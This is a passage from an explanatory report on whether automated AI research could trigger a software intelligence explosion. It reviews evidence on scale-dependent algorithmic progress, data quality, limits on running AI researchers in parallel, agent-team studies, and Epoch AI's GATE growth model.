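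The gains also overlapped. When the researchers reverted four components together, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, compared with the 3.43 expected from the separate estimates. They compared this kind of test to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, and the test would then exaggerate how much engines have improved.

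Next, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and measured how much more compute an LSTM needed to predict text equally well. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10¹⁶. Older and newer Transformers, by contrast, improved with compute at almost the same rate.

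The other change that depended on scale was a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and the amount of training text should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much more compute is needed under the older rule. The difference is small at 10²⁰ operations but grows to a factor of nearly 10 at 2 × 10²³, their estimate of the frontier in 2025.

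They extrapolated the LSTM and Transformer curves to the same frontier and added a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, taken from earlier studies. The total efficiency gain was a factor of 21,400. The Transformer contributed a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla rule a factor of nearly 10. Together they account for 91 percent of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

The total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 was 6,930-fold, or 2.23-fold a year. That is about a third of the 22,000-fold gain they had set out to explain. A revised version of the paper lowers the total to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, but the same two changes account for most of it.

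### How growing compute can look like steady invention

In the study, each design's prediction error falls towards a floor that no model can get below. The distance from the floor shrinks as C^(−α), where C is training compute and α is the steepness of the curve. The revised paper puts α at 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two errors equal shows how the Transformer's advantage grows:

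gain ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

Suppose that labs switch to the Transformer when their largest runs take 10¹⁸ operations, and that nobody discovers anything afterwards. Training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the historical rate that Gundlach and colleagues used. The fitted curves then give the following gains over an LSTM:

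| Years since the switch | Training compute | Gain if compute grows | Gain if compute stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10¹⁸ | 91× | 91× |
| 2 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 280× | 91× |
| 4 | 3.1 × 10²⁰ | 850× | 91× |
| 6 | 5.5 × 10²¹ | 2,600× | 91× |
| 8 | 9.7 × 10²² | 7,800× | 91× |

Comparing each year's best model with an LSTM would suggest that software was improving by about 75 percent a year, but comparing it with the first year's Transformer would show no improvement. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a slightly different calculation, in which a fixed set of modern algorithms appears to improve by 63 percent a year.

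### What this means for a loop on fixed chips

Ho knew of no model of the loop that counted larger training runs as a source of software progress, so he thought existing models overstated how much researchers contributed to that progress.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes an extreme version of this problem:

C = min(A, T) · T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to a million adds nothing, because there is too little compute to make use of the better algorithms, so researchers could make major discoveries without AI becoming more capable.

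The historical record suggests a milder effect. In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), James Tillman used Gundlach and colleagues' figures to calculate how much efficiency would have improved from 2017 to 2025 if training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. The gain falls from 21,400-fold to 155-fold, and efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of about every 7, so progress would have been roughly half as fast.

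Even that may be too generous, because almost all of the remaining gain comes from switching to the Transformer, which a lab can do only once. The smaller improvements and mixture of experts together raised efficiency by a factor of about 2.7 over the eight years, or 13 percent a year. If that were all the progress available on fixed compute, AI researchers would need to speed up that progress enormously just to match the recent trend.

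Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) mainly argues that an explosion could overcome a shortage of data, but it takes the objection seriously. If fixed training compute halved the pace of algorithmic progress, it would also halve r, which "could very plausibly block" an explosion.

Halving r would also cancel the increase from Ho's faster rate of software progress and bring r back to about 1, even before accounting for scarce experiments. But the halving comes from a study of pre-training algorithms, while Ho's figure of 10 includes data and post-training. Nobody has measured how much of that progress would remain if compute were held fixed.

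### How far the evidence stretches

Gundlach told Ho that his team was short of compute, and its largest Transformers took only about 10¹⁸ operations to train. The results at 10²³ are therefore extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. By the fitted curves, an LSTM would need nearly 10²⁷ operations to match a Transformer trained with 10²³, but the largest LSTM run in the experiments Ho described took less than 10¹⁷. Nobody knows whether the LSTM's curve stays straight for another ten orders of magnitude. The Transformer's true advantage is larger than the estimate if that curve flattens, and smaller if LSTMs would scale better with more careful tuning.

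Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent either way to test how much it affected their estimate. The total gain for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, compared with their revised estimate of 3,360 times. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. An earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers gained more from extra compute than LSTMs did, so there is better evidence that the effect exists than there is for its size.

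The effect's implications for future algorithms are less clear. A leading lab already has enough chips for large training runs, so it would benefit at once if its AI researchers discovered something as good as the Transformer. Ho thought such discoveries were probably hard to make, since human researchers would otherwise have made them already, but he accepted that a large number of very capable AI researchers might succeed where people had not.

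Tillman argued that scale dependence could even make an explosion more likely. If larger training runs make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, the small number of big discoveries so far is weak evidence of how many remain. A self-improvement loop that started when labs could train models with 10³² operations might find many algorithms that are useless at 10²⁷. This argument is a reason to be less confident about whether an explosion will happen, but it isn't evidence that the undiscovered algorithms exist.

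Labs may also have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI researchers with fixed compute would look for different algorithms, as academic researchers with few chips already do to some extent. It also reports that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level of text prediction 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Growing compute cannot explain that gain, since the target stayed the same and the runs got shorter. The figure measures training time, so it includes tricks that make chips run faster without reducing the number of operations. Even so, the gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that almost nothing was left to find at small scale.

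Other evidence suggests that Gundlach and colleagues understated scale dependence. They treated mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, but Tillman cites two later studies that found the gain grew with compute. The studies disagree considerably about its size, with one finding a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰.

More seriously, the experiments could not have detected gains from better data, because the researchers measured progress by how well models predict text from one fixed dataset. They also did not test post-training. Ho noted in February 2026 that AI had improved a great deal over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with algorithms that help only as training runs get larger. He thought better data was the likelier explanation.

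### Better data as a way round the bottleneck

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge compared two open language models with almost the same architecture and training setup, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3. He attributed Qwen3's far better performance almost entirely to its training data. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, which Millidge likened to drilling a child for an exam from birth.

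He offered no measurements but proposed training old and new designs on both old and new data, much the same test as Ho and Whitfill's.

Patel and Han ran a small version of that test in 2026, in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, while the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Measured in orders of magnitude, data contributed about two-thirds of the combined gain.

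The gains from newer recipes and newer data overlap. Multiplied together, they would make training 44 times as efficient, but the newest recipe with the newest data was only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest recipe with the oldest data. That is 1.57 times a year, well below the lowest estimates that Ho collected. The experiment left out post-training, synthetic data and data bought from human experts, which are probably among the most important recent improvements. Still, the 1.57 figure measures what public pre-training methods achieved at a small, fixed scale more directly than anything in the observational studies.

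Better data could get around the bottleneck because improving data doesn't obviously require larger training runs. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that many past improvements are the sort that automated researchers could find by trial and error, training models on different selections of text and keeping whatever works.

But the gains from filtering text may shrink as models grow. Patel and Han suggested that this is because a large model, unlike a small one, has room to learn almost everything. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same pages many times. Tillman cites a study which found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. A leading lab with a fixed supply of chips would already be training large models, so it might get much less than a factor of 12 from this kind of work.

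Filtering can also improve training data only so far, because the supply of text is finite. Most of the text collections in the experiment were different selections from the same web crawl. Once better selection stops helping, AI systems would have to write better data themselves.

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that improving training data gets harder once AI is better than people. Until then, companies can pay experts to demonstrate what they know. After that, AI has to spend time and scarce compute producing examples better than any it has seen. Forethought expects this to slow the self-improvement loop but not stop it from accelerating. Even if every step takes 50 percent longer, each can still be quicker than the one before. That holds only if the percentage slowdown stays about the same. If each improvement in data needs more compute than the last,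 a fixed stock of chips would limit those improvements as well.

Tillman thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce its successes, and small models often fail every time. This would matter less to a leading lab, whose models are already large enough for the method to work. There is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate how much further reinforcement learning can improve a model of a given size.

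### Ho's forecast

Looking into software progress made Ho think an explosion was less likely, mainly because he expects strong compute bottlenecks. He did not think they were strong enough to rule one out, so he gave a 15 percent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in a year.

At his best guess for the recent rate, that would be five years of software progress in one year. If half of the recent progress depended on growing training runs, it would be ten years of the progress possible with a fixed stock of chips. Ho gave no calculation for the 15 percent, and the evidence could support a noticeably higher or lower figure.

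## Limits on how many AI researchers can work in parallel

Ho's doubts about an explosion come mainly from a shortage of chips, but another limit would apply even to a lab with all the chips it wanted. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell argues that only so many researchers can do useful work at once. The report summarises his longer paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*.

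### Why a second team may add nothing

A company that doubles everything that goes into a factory can at least double its output by building a second, identical factory. Doubling the number of researchers doesn't guarantee twice the progress, because ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A second team that repeats the first team's work just reproduces a result that everyone already has. More researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

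The standard law of motion partly accounts for limits on parallel work when λ is below 1. But however small λ is, the law still implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. With the λ of 0.39 that Erdil and colleagues estimated for Stockfish, about 1.3 trillion times as much research effort would produce a year of progress in ten minutes.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers an alternative with much weaker returns, in which the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers. Going from 1,000 researchers to a million would then only double the growth rate. Even under this equation, the growth rate has no upper limit as the number of researchers increases.

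Trammell's counterexample is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to think of possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at once, but someone would have to build it first.

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which discusses crash programmes to build human-level AI, had already pointed out that money does less to speed up a project when researchers have to solve its sub-problems in sequence or when each test takes a long time.

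### A ceiling that depends on tools

Trammell calls the tools and methods for dividing, coordinating and combining research "parallelization technology". His rule is that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, this technology or the research inputs themselves. In the notation of the standard law of motion, the rule amounts to

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · min(R, P)^λ

R is the number of researchers available and P is the number that current tools can put to use. If a lab has a million AI researchers but can use only 10,000 of them at once, the other 990,000 add nothing until the tools improve.

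Ho and Whitfill describe an earlier version of Trammell's model in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. That version combines research input with the current quality of software in a constant-elasticity formula with ρ below 0, so software quality limits how much research input a lab can use. They note that this solves the problem of instant progress but makes the model harder to estimate.

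Trammell thinks P has usually grown fast enough that the main constraint has been a lack of researchers. If he is right, historical records contain little information about the ceiling, because human research has rarely reached it.

Other models cap the contribution of AI researchers for a different reason. In Tadepalli's model, even with unlimited compute, research capacity can reach at most L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)), where L is human labour, α here is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is 0.5, the maximum is 100 times human labour when AI can do 90 percent of the tasks and 10,000 times when it can do 99 percent. This ceiling disappears once AI can do every task, which is when Trammell's ceiling would matter most.

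### Three cases

The outcome of a loop on fixed chips then depends on how fast P grows compared with the number of AI researchers. Suppose r is 1.25 (λ = 1, β = 0.8), so the ordinary loop would explode. The lab starts with 1,000 AI researchers, its tools let exactly that many work in parallel, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers, so after ten doublings there are about a million.

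| Growth in P with each doubling of AI researchers | Researchers the lab can use after ten doublings | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 million | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 87% | 510,000 | 3.2 months | 3.7 years |
| 74% | 260,000 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 41% | 32,000 | 3 years 3 months | 15 years |

The first row is Trammell's first case, in which parallelization technology keeps up with the number of researchers and the conventional result holds. The second row is an example of his middle case, in which the technology grows more slowly than the number of researchers and progress still accelerates, but more slowly than in the first row. In the third row, the technology grows just fast enough for steady exponential progress. Trammell describes the middle case as one where parallelization technology improves faster than the technological frontier.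 In this simplified equation, it has to improve faster than ideas get harder to find.

The last row goes beyond his three cases. In that row, the tools fall so far behind that progress slows even though r is above 1.

With an r of 1.25, the tools have to improve almost as fast as the population grows. A higher r makes this much easier. Ho and Whitfill's formula gives an r of roughly 2 for tenfold yearly software progress, before the correction for fixed compute. At that r, P has to grow by only 41 percent with each doubling of researchers for exponential progress to continue, and faster growth in P produces an explosion.

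*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which would let a lab run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after a little over a year. At an r of 1.25, the lab's tools would have to let it use about 10 times as many researchers by then just to keep growth steady. The compute estimate includes better and more plentiful hardware, so the number of AI researchers would grow more slowly on a fixed stock of chips.

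### Serial experiments and the cost of coordination

Trammell shows that no lab could have enough chips to run every possible experiment on AI models at once and pick the best result. Even if each parameter could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. With today's storage, a device holding them all would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

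Realistic experiments also have what he calls serial depth, because some of the calculations in training a model have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a lab run more experiments side by side, but beyond a certain point they don't make each experiment finish sooner. If each improvement builds on the result of the previous experiment, and each experiment takes three days, a lab can make only about 120 improvements a year this way.

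The other source of the limit is coordination. A million AI researchers have to avoid duplicating one another's work, learn from one another's results, decide who works on what, and combine their discoveries into one system.

AI researchers may be much better than people at working together. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell therefore expects that replacing human researchers with AI could bring a large one-time jump in the number who can usefully work together. Further increases would require the tools to keep improving.

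A large enough jump could postpone the coordination limit until most of the consequences people worry about had already arrived, though it would not shorten the experiments. Suppose that P grows by only 41 percent with each doubling of researchers, but that the tools initially let the lab use ten times as many researchers as it has. The population catches up with the ceiling once software has become 100 times as efficient. If the tools initially let the lab use 1,000 times as many, the population catches up only after a millionfold gain, which is more than the 100,000-fold gain in Davidson's definition of an explosion.

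### What Trammell concludes

Trammell writes that "Automating R&D will still probably produce a technological explosion", and that parallelization bottlenecks will not necessarily delay one. He claims that the usual evidence for an explosion, and especially for its timing, is incomplete.

That evidence compares how fast software has improved with how fast research inputs have grown. If software has improved more slowly, both his model and the standard one predict that a loop on fixed inputs will fizzle. If software has improved faster, the standard model predicts an explosion. His model also requires an estimate of how quickly parallelization technology can improve, so past growth rates alone cannot establish that an explosion will happen.

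Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) stated in its heading for the report that these constraints could "delay, or even prevent" a singularity. Trammell's third case allows for prevention, but he considers an explosion the more likely outcome, which the heading omits.

### Smarter researchers, shorter experiments and better teams

Trammell accepts the most obvious reply, that AI researchers will become more intelligent as well as more numerous. AI systems may improve their research taste, or judgement about what is worth trying, much faster than people can. A researcher who finds the right design on the second attempt instead of the tenth needs fewer rounds of testing, so better judgement reduces the amount of work that must be done in sequence. The limit he describes applies to growth in the number of researchers, which he says is the main source of acceleration in most models of the loop.

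However, some arguments for superintelligence depend heavily on having many AI systems. *From AGI to ASI* considers the possibility that training on human writing will keep each system at about the human level, and suggests that large groups of them might still become superintelligent together. If progress had to come from groups, the ability to coordinate them would matter even more.

Trammell also expects AI teams to become more diverse. Copies of the same model now tend to share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI researchers think more differently from one another than human colleagues do. AI researchers also presumably won't leave to start rival companies, which could help keep a lab's knowledge in one place.

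Faster chips would shorten experiments, but software-only improvement doesn't include them. Better software can also shorten experiments. For example, the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level has fallen 700-fold, which makes it hard to argue that research steps have a fixed minimum time. But a lab that uses its efficiency gains to train a more capable model may wait just as long for the result.

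AI systems could also improve the tools for coordination. Trammell gives Anthropic's agent teams as an example of parallelization technology, since they let one project use more compute at once. He regards raising the limit on parallel work as a research problem like any other, which has its own difficulties and can itself be parallelized only so far. AI researchers may be good at solving it, but that has to be measured.

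### How agent teams scaled in 2026

How much parallel work speeds up a task seems to depend heavily on the task's structure. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, found that teams of language models follow classical laws of distributed computing, the best known of which is Amdahl's law. If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, ten workers finish it about five times as fast as one, a hundred workers finish it about nine times as fast, and no number of workers can finish it more than ten times as fast. Reducing the sequential part to a hundredth raises the maximum to 100 times. Trammell's parallelization technology would have to deliver this kind of improvement repeatedly.

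Adding agents often does little to improve performance. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent on ten benchmarks of reasoning, coding and tool use, giving them all the same tools and model. One system scored higher than the single agent, but the difference was within the margin of error. The other five scored between 2.6 and 11.3 percentage points lower and cost more. The model was GPT-4.1, which was already old, so newer models may cooperate better.

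A separate comparison used GAIA, a test of general assistants. A system that organised its agents as it worked, in the style of Claude Code, scored 67 percent, more than 20 points above the best system not based on Claude. Differences between the underlying models may account for part of the gap.

Better organisation can help a good deal. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in the ArXivMath benchmark. Agents working independently solved 35 percent of them, a team of four solved 57 percent, and a system that divided the work into phases solved 78 percent. The phased system made its agents explore alternatives, because agents in a simpler arrangement tended to settle on one line of reasoning. It also had a team check each promising answer.

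This gives some support to the view that parallelization technology will improve quickly, since the gains came from ideas borrowed from human management and needed no new model. But the 78 percent solve rate represents only 18 problems, compared with 8 for the independent agents, and the solve rates don't account for how much compute each arrangement used. They also measure whether agents reached the right answer, whereas Trammell's P depends on how much faster a larger population makes progress.

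Larger groups of AI agents can struggle even with everyday tasks. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four settings in which agents shared something, such as a budget or a codebase. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents stalled as teams grew. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents that shared a budget. AI researchers in one lab should avoid some of these conflicts because they would presumably work towards a common goal. They would still have to share chips.

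The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents mostly help people solve many problems sooner, and that their benefit on harder problems shrinks very quickly. He reports that OpenAI's use of tokens (the units of text that models process) rose 124-fold per researcher, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. But a shortage of chips for experiments could explain this gap as well as poor coordination could.

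The introduction to Naam's essay mentions an apparent counterexample, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Many people attribute the solution to a large swarm of agents, but it is hard to know how much its size contributed without seeing how smaller swarms would have done on the same problem. Naam says there is less experimental data than he would like and that the returns could change.

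### Testing larger and larger populations

Trammell proposes to measure the limit directly by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period. He suggests using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight chips. Researchers would look for the number of agents beyond which extra ones mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. They would then give the agents better coordination tools and see how much that number changed.

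The experiment has to account for the fact that a larger population will also use up the easy improvements sooner. Researchers could compare 10 agents working for 100 days with 1,000 agents working for one day. Both groups would put in the same total effort, so a difference in their progress would show how much working in parallel slows research. Researchers would also have to give each agent the same amount of compute for experiments in both groups, or a shortage of chips would look like a failure of coordination.

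Trammell also suggests studying the improvements already made to the speedrun. If two improvements work independently, different researchers could have found them at the same time, but if one helps only once the other is in place, they probably had to come in order. Gundlach and colleagues found a hint of the second pattern when they removed four modern components at once, since each component seemed valuable partly because the others were there.

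The speedrun would probably understate the problem of having to run experiments one after another. Its training runs take minutes, so agents can test many ideas in sequence each day, whereas the final training run for a model like GPT-4.5 takes months.

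## Economy-wide models and the small share of growth due to research

Most of the limits discussed so far apply to a lab that has to improve its software without more chips. An economy that automates ordinary work can build more chips, along with the power stations and factories they depend on. Erdil and Barnett could therefore doubt a software explosion and still expect AI to accelerate economic growth enormously.

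In the 2025 Epoch AI essay that contains their argument about compute, Erdil and Barnett also described a loop in which AI takes over jobs throughout the economy, output rises, and people invest part of the extra output in chips and other capital, which allows AI to do still more work. They thought growth might eventually reach ten times today's rate or more. They called this a "general automation explosion" and expected AI to displace workers in many industries before science sped up dramatically.

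The loop depends on turning labour into something investment can buy. In today's economy, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains. If AI can do the work, investment can add AI workers along with machines, so the gains no longer have to shrink.

### How much research has contributed to growth

Erdil and Barnett argued that research would play a fairly small part in growth from AI because it has played a small part in past growth. US output per hour of work grew about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022. About half of that came from giving each worker more capital, and 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity.

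The Bureau of Labor Statistics credits research funded by private firms with about 0.2 of those 0.8 points. Erdil and Barnett added another 0.2 for public research, using an estimate by the economists Fieldhouse and Mertens, which brings the total to 0.4 points, or about a fifth of the growth in output per hour. Erdil and Barnett credited much of the remaining productivity growth to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

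The United States spends about $1 trillion a year on private research and $5 trillion on capital investment, a ratio close to that of their contributions to growth. Erdil and Barnett also estimated that a 1 percent increase in labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, roughly five times the effect of a 1 percent increase in research.

This is a good reason to expect most of AI's revenue to come from ordinary work. However, the accounting probably understates research's contribution to growth. Better technology makes it worthwhile to buy more capital, so part of capital's contribution is an indirect effect of research. In a standard growth model with labour's elasticity at 0.6, the long-run effect of 0.4 points of productivity growth is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.7 points. That is still only just over a third of the 1.9 points.

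The figures also don't show that ordinary work is the best use of the first AI workers. By Erdil and Barnett's estimate, the country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. If labour in general has only five times the effect on output, an extra dollar spent on research labour may raise output by up to four times as much as an extra dollar spent on labour in general. The advantage is smaller if much of research's effect comes from equipment. Companies might still prefer ordinary work, because most of the benefits of their research go to others. But a shortage of AI workers would strengthen the case for using them for research first.

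The small past share of growth due to research also does not limit a feedback loop inside one industry. The national figures average over all research, from drug trials to car design, in a period when research effort grew by a few percent a year. The GATE model, described below, puts worldwide spending on AI software research at $5 billion a year at the start of 2025, half a percent of what American companies spend on all research. Returns in such a small field could be far above average without visibly changing the national figures, and a software loop would increase the field's research effort by orders of magnitude. Whether the loop accelerates depends on the returns to software research and the need for experiments, which the growth accounts do not measure.

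Growth is also an incomplete measure of research's value. Faster research into chips, cyberattacks or weapons could shift power between countries long before it added much to economic output, and a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than the sales it generated. Erdil and Barnett's argument about economic value can be right even if research is the part of AI that governments have most reason to watch.

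### From investment to automation in GATE

Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, including Barnett, Ho and Sevilla, turned the broad-automation loop into a model of the world economy in *GATE* (2025). The name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, where "endogenous" means that investment and technical progress come from inside the model.

Each year, an imaginary planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research. The planner chooses the split that gives people the most benefit over time. In the default version of the model, the planner knows in advance that AI will eventually be able to do every task.

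Spending on chips adds to the stock of compute, of which 30 percent wears out each year. Buying chips faster costs more for each one, because manufacturers have to expand a complicated supply chain:

total cost = Q/(χ · a · H) · [(a · I · H/Q + 1)^χ − 1]

Q is the existing stock of compute, H is the compute that a dollar buys and I is what the new chips would cost at normal prices. By default, χ is 4 and a is 2 years. If the world buys half as much compute in a year as it already has, it pays 3.75 times the normal price. This rises to 10 times if it buys as much as it already has, and 100 times if it buys three times as much. In GATE, the world can therefore end a chip shortage, but doing so quickly is very expensive.

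Better software makes every existing chip more effective, unlike better hardware, which improves only new chips. The planner splits the resulting effective compute between training models and running them.

More training lets AI do more kinds of work. The largest training run starts at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, when AI can do about 10 percent of tasks. That share starts to rise at the equivalent of about 3 × 10³⁰ operations, part of which can come from running models for longer on each problem. Each further tenfold increase automates roughly another 15 percent of tasks, until AI can do all of them at about 3 × 10³⁶.

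The rest of the compute runs AI workers. Matching one person's work for a year takes 10¹⁵ operations on the easiest task and 10²⁴ on the hardest. The AI workers raise output, the planner invests some of the increase, and the cycle repeats.

The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so the work that only people can do limits the whole economy's output, much as it limits research in Tadepalli's model. The table shows how far the economy's total labour input can rise above human labour alone with unlimited AI workers on every automated task.

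| Share of tasks automated | Default, displaced people change jobs | Default, nobody changes jobs | Elasticity of 0.17, displaced people change jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5× | 1.7× | 1.5× |
| 50% | 5.8× | 2.9× | 2.3× |
| 90% | 345× | 34× | 16× |

Even at an elasticity of 0.17, the lowest that users can choose, automating half of all tasks can more than double the labour input. If that happens over a few years, growth will be extremely fast by historical standards, even though many tasks still need people.

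### What GATE assumes about research

Software efficiency S, which starts at 1, follows a version of the law of motion from earlier sections:

growth rate of S = θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ · (1 − log S / log S_max)

Here I is the money spent on software research, and φ, like β, makes progress harder as software improves. The last term slows progress further as software approaches a maximum, S_max. Hardware efficiency, measured relative to its starting level, follows the same equation with its own parameter values.

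The model also has a limit on total physical compute, which comes from how much heat the Earth can get rid of.

| Quantity | Starting value | Default ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 1 | 10,000 |
| Hardware efficiency, operations a year per dollar | 10¹⁸ | 10²³ |
| Physical compute, operations a year | not a fixed input | 2 × 10³⁸ |

The software ceiling matters most for whether an explosion can occur. Davidson's definition of an explosion requires a 100,000-fold gain from software alone, but GATE's default ceiling is 10,000, which rules out such an explosion before the simulation begins. The *GATE* paper's table and the online documentation both give this default, though one heading in the paper gives 100,000.

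There is little evidence for either number. One estimate, which compares the compute used to train a leading image classifier with a theoretical minimum, suggests room for a 10-billion-fold improvement. Another, which compares an estimate of the compute needed to train human-level AI with the amount a human brain uses in its first 30 years, suggests room for a trillionfold improvement. The 10,000 comes from the more cautious argument that software has improved by about that much since 2014 and could plausibly do so again. Epoch AI's documentation gives a plausible range of 100 to a trillion.

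The paper does not report what happens if only software improves, but its equation gives a good idea. In GATE, research depends on money, not on the number or ability of AI researchers. Better software therefore helps only indirectly, by making the economy richer so that the planner can spend more on research.

Extra spending has little effect because the default λ is 0.14. Raising spending on software research from $5 billion to $110 trillion, the world's entire current output, would make software improve only about four times as fast. If spending stays at $5 billion, software efficiency grows 70 percent a year at first, but with the values in the paper's table, growth falls to 25 percent once software is ten times as efficient and to 8 percent once it is a hundred times as efficient.

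The online version's documentation lists the returns to software research, λ/φ, as 1.25, while the paper's table implies about 0.44. The paper adjusts λ because useful research grows less than proportionally with spending, but does not adjust φ to match. With returns of 1.25, growth falls somewhat less, to 41 and 21 percent at the same two points. Growth slows in both versions because nothing in the equation replaces the missing growth in spending.

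Potlogea and Ho acknowledged in a note to *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that a software intelligence explosion, as usually described, can't happen in GATE. In the model, software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by roughly 1,000 percent. GATE is therefore not evidence against an explosion, because it omits the feedback that would cause one. It also omits experimental compute, so it does not test Erdil and Barnett's reason for thinking the feedback would stall.

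### The default results

Epoch AI's 2025 post introducing its *GATE* model reported growth of 2 to 20 times the usual 3 percent a year while automation was under way. Potlogea and Ho later wrote that in the default simulation, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year, a common definition of explosive growth, requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The default simulation reaches 23 percent growth in 2027, which they called extremely unlikely.

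Three changes to the model make its growth forecasts more conservative. One reduces the effect of research spending, because companies can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. Another makes investors unsure whether AI can automate more than 30 percent of tasks. The third assumes people can't change jobs when AI takes over their work. With all three, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

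This makes the acceleration look fairly robust to these particular objections. That is less surprising given that all the versions assume enough compute will eventually automate every task, including physical ones. In GATE, AI workers can replace people completely without robots or other special equipment.

This growth also happens without any improvement in technology outside AI. The model holds total factor productivity constant, so AI discovers no new medicines, materials or production methods. The result supports Erdil and Barnett's claim that the economy could grow explosively without a surge in general research. It can't show that automation would contribute more than such research, because the model leaves that research out. Including it would presumably make growth even faster.

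Epoch AI says in GATE's documentation that the model's results are conditional on its assumptions and are not Epoch's forecasts. It recommends the model mainly for studying the general dynamics of automation, and expects it to predict poorly close to and after full automation. For example, training in the model stops once AI can do everything people do, because the model contains no valuable tasks beyond human ability.

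### What reviewers thought of it

Epoch AI published a largely favourable review of GATE by the economist Ben Golub. He expected its treatment of technology to become a benchmark for economists, and particularly liked its distinction between software progress, which improves all existing chips, and hardware progress, which improves only new ones. He also praised its serious treatment of bottlenecks.

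Golub's main criticism was that the model uses one fixed number to describe how human and AI work fit together. AI might at first do routine tasks that make experienced workers more valuable, and later supervise or replace those same workers. New tasks could also appear as AI automates old ones. He thought many of the model's qualitative predictions might be fragile if the relationship between human and AI work changed over time or varied across the economy.

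He also wanted the model to include taxes and subsidies, which could greatly affect when automation happens. The planner's choices don't reflect the conflicting incentives of real companies, which may invest too little because others benefit from their research, or too much because they are racing for a monopoly. AI can also harm people who have no say in a company's decisions, so Golub doubted that more research would always be better for society.

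The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin were much more critical of the near-term numbers. In their podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, both put the chance of growth above 20 percent in 2027 at around one in a thousand, and studying the model did not noticeably raise their estimates. They pointed out that growth this fast would require large gains almost everywhere, including among people who mine by hand or clean houses in poor countries. Even if AI could immediately do all remote work, there would be too little time to build the equipment to automate physical work.

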